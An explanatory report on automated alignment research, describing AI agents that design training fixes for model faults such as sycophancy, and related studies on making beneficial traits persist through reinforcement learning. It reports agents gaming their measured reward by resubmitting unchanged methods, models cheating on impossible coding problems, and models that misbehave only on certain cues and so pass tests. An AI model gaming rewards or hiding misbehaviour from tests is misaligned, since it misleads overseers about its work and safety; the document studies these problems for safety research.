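The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 on three tests, the ordinary average is 0.37 and the geometric mean is 0.29. If one test shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero, so a method cannot succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

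For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on another test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size, and nearly always to simulated conversations in which another model tried to provoke the fault. When the agents had only one test to work with, the improvement did not generalise, which fits Anthropic's finding that safety training needs variety. However, the repairs were partial. In two single runs of the full system on sycophancy, the best methods achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

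The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers worked on. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated to raise their own measured reward in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of the reported methods came from a run with confirmed cheating.

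In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. It had not yet been through most of its planned safety training, so the new data replaced missing training and did not repair a failure. The main experiments have a similar limitation, because the open models already had their faults when the agents received them, and nobody had first trained them on a faulty reward and then corrected it.

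*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects more broadly that much safety research involves judgements that are hard to check, and that automated researchers could make systematic errors in these judgements that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that is still unsafe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results apply only where good tests exist. A model that misbehaves only in response to certain cues would pass those tests unless they included the cues.

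They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The closest evidence comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, who tried to prevent such faults in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Even when all of these conversations were about health, the model cheated less on impossible coding problems, scoring 0.40 for avoiding such cheating, compared with 0.14 for a model trained on the usual data. Rewarding general helpfulness in similar conversations brought no significant gain, so the benefit came from the traits that were rewarded.

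Jagadeesh and colleagues then took a model that had learned these traits and trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model from before reinforcement learning. Because the second model had not been through reinforcement learning, the smaller drop may come from long training in general rather than from the traits it rewarded. If long reinforcement learning does make behaviour harder to change, the same could be true of bad habits learned from a faulty reward, and a few dozen steps of training on good examples might not remove them.
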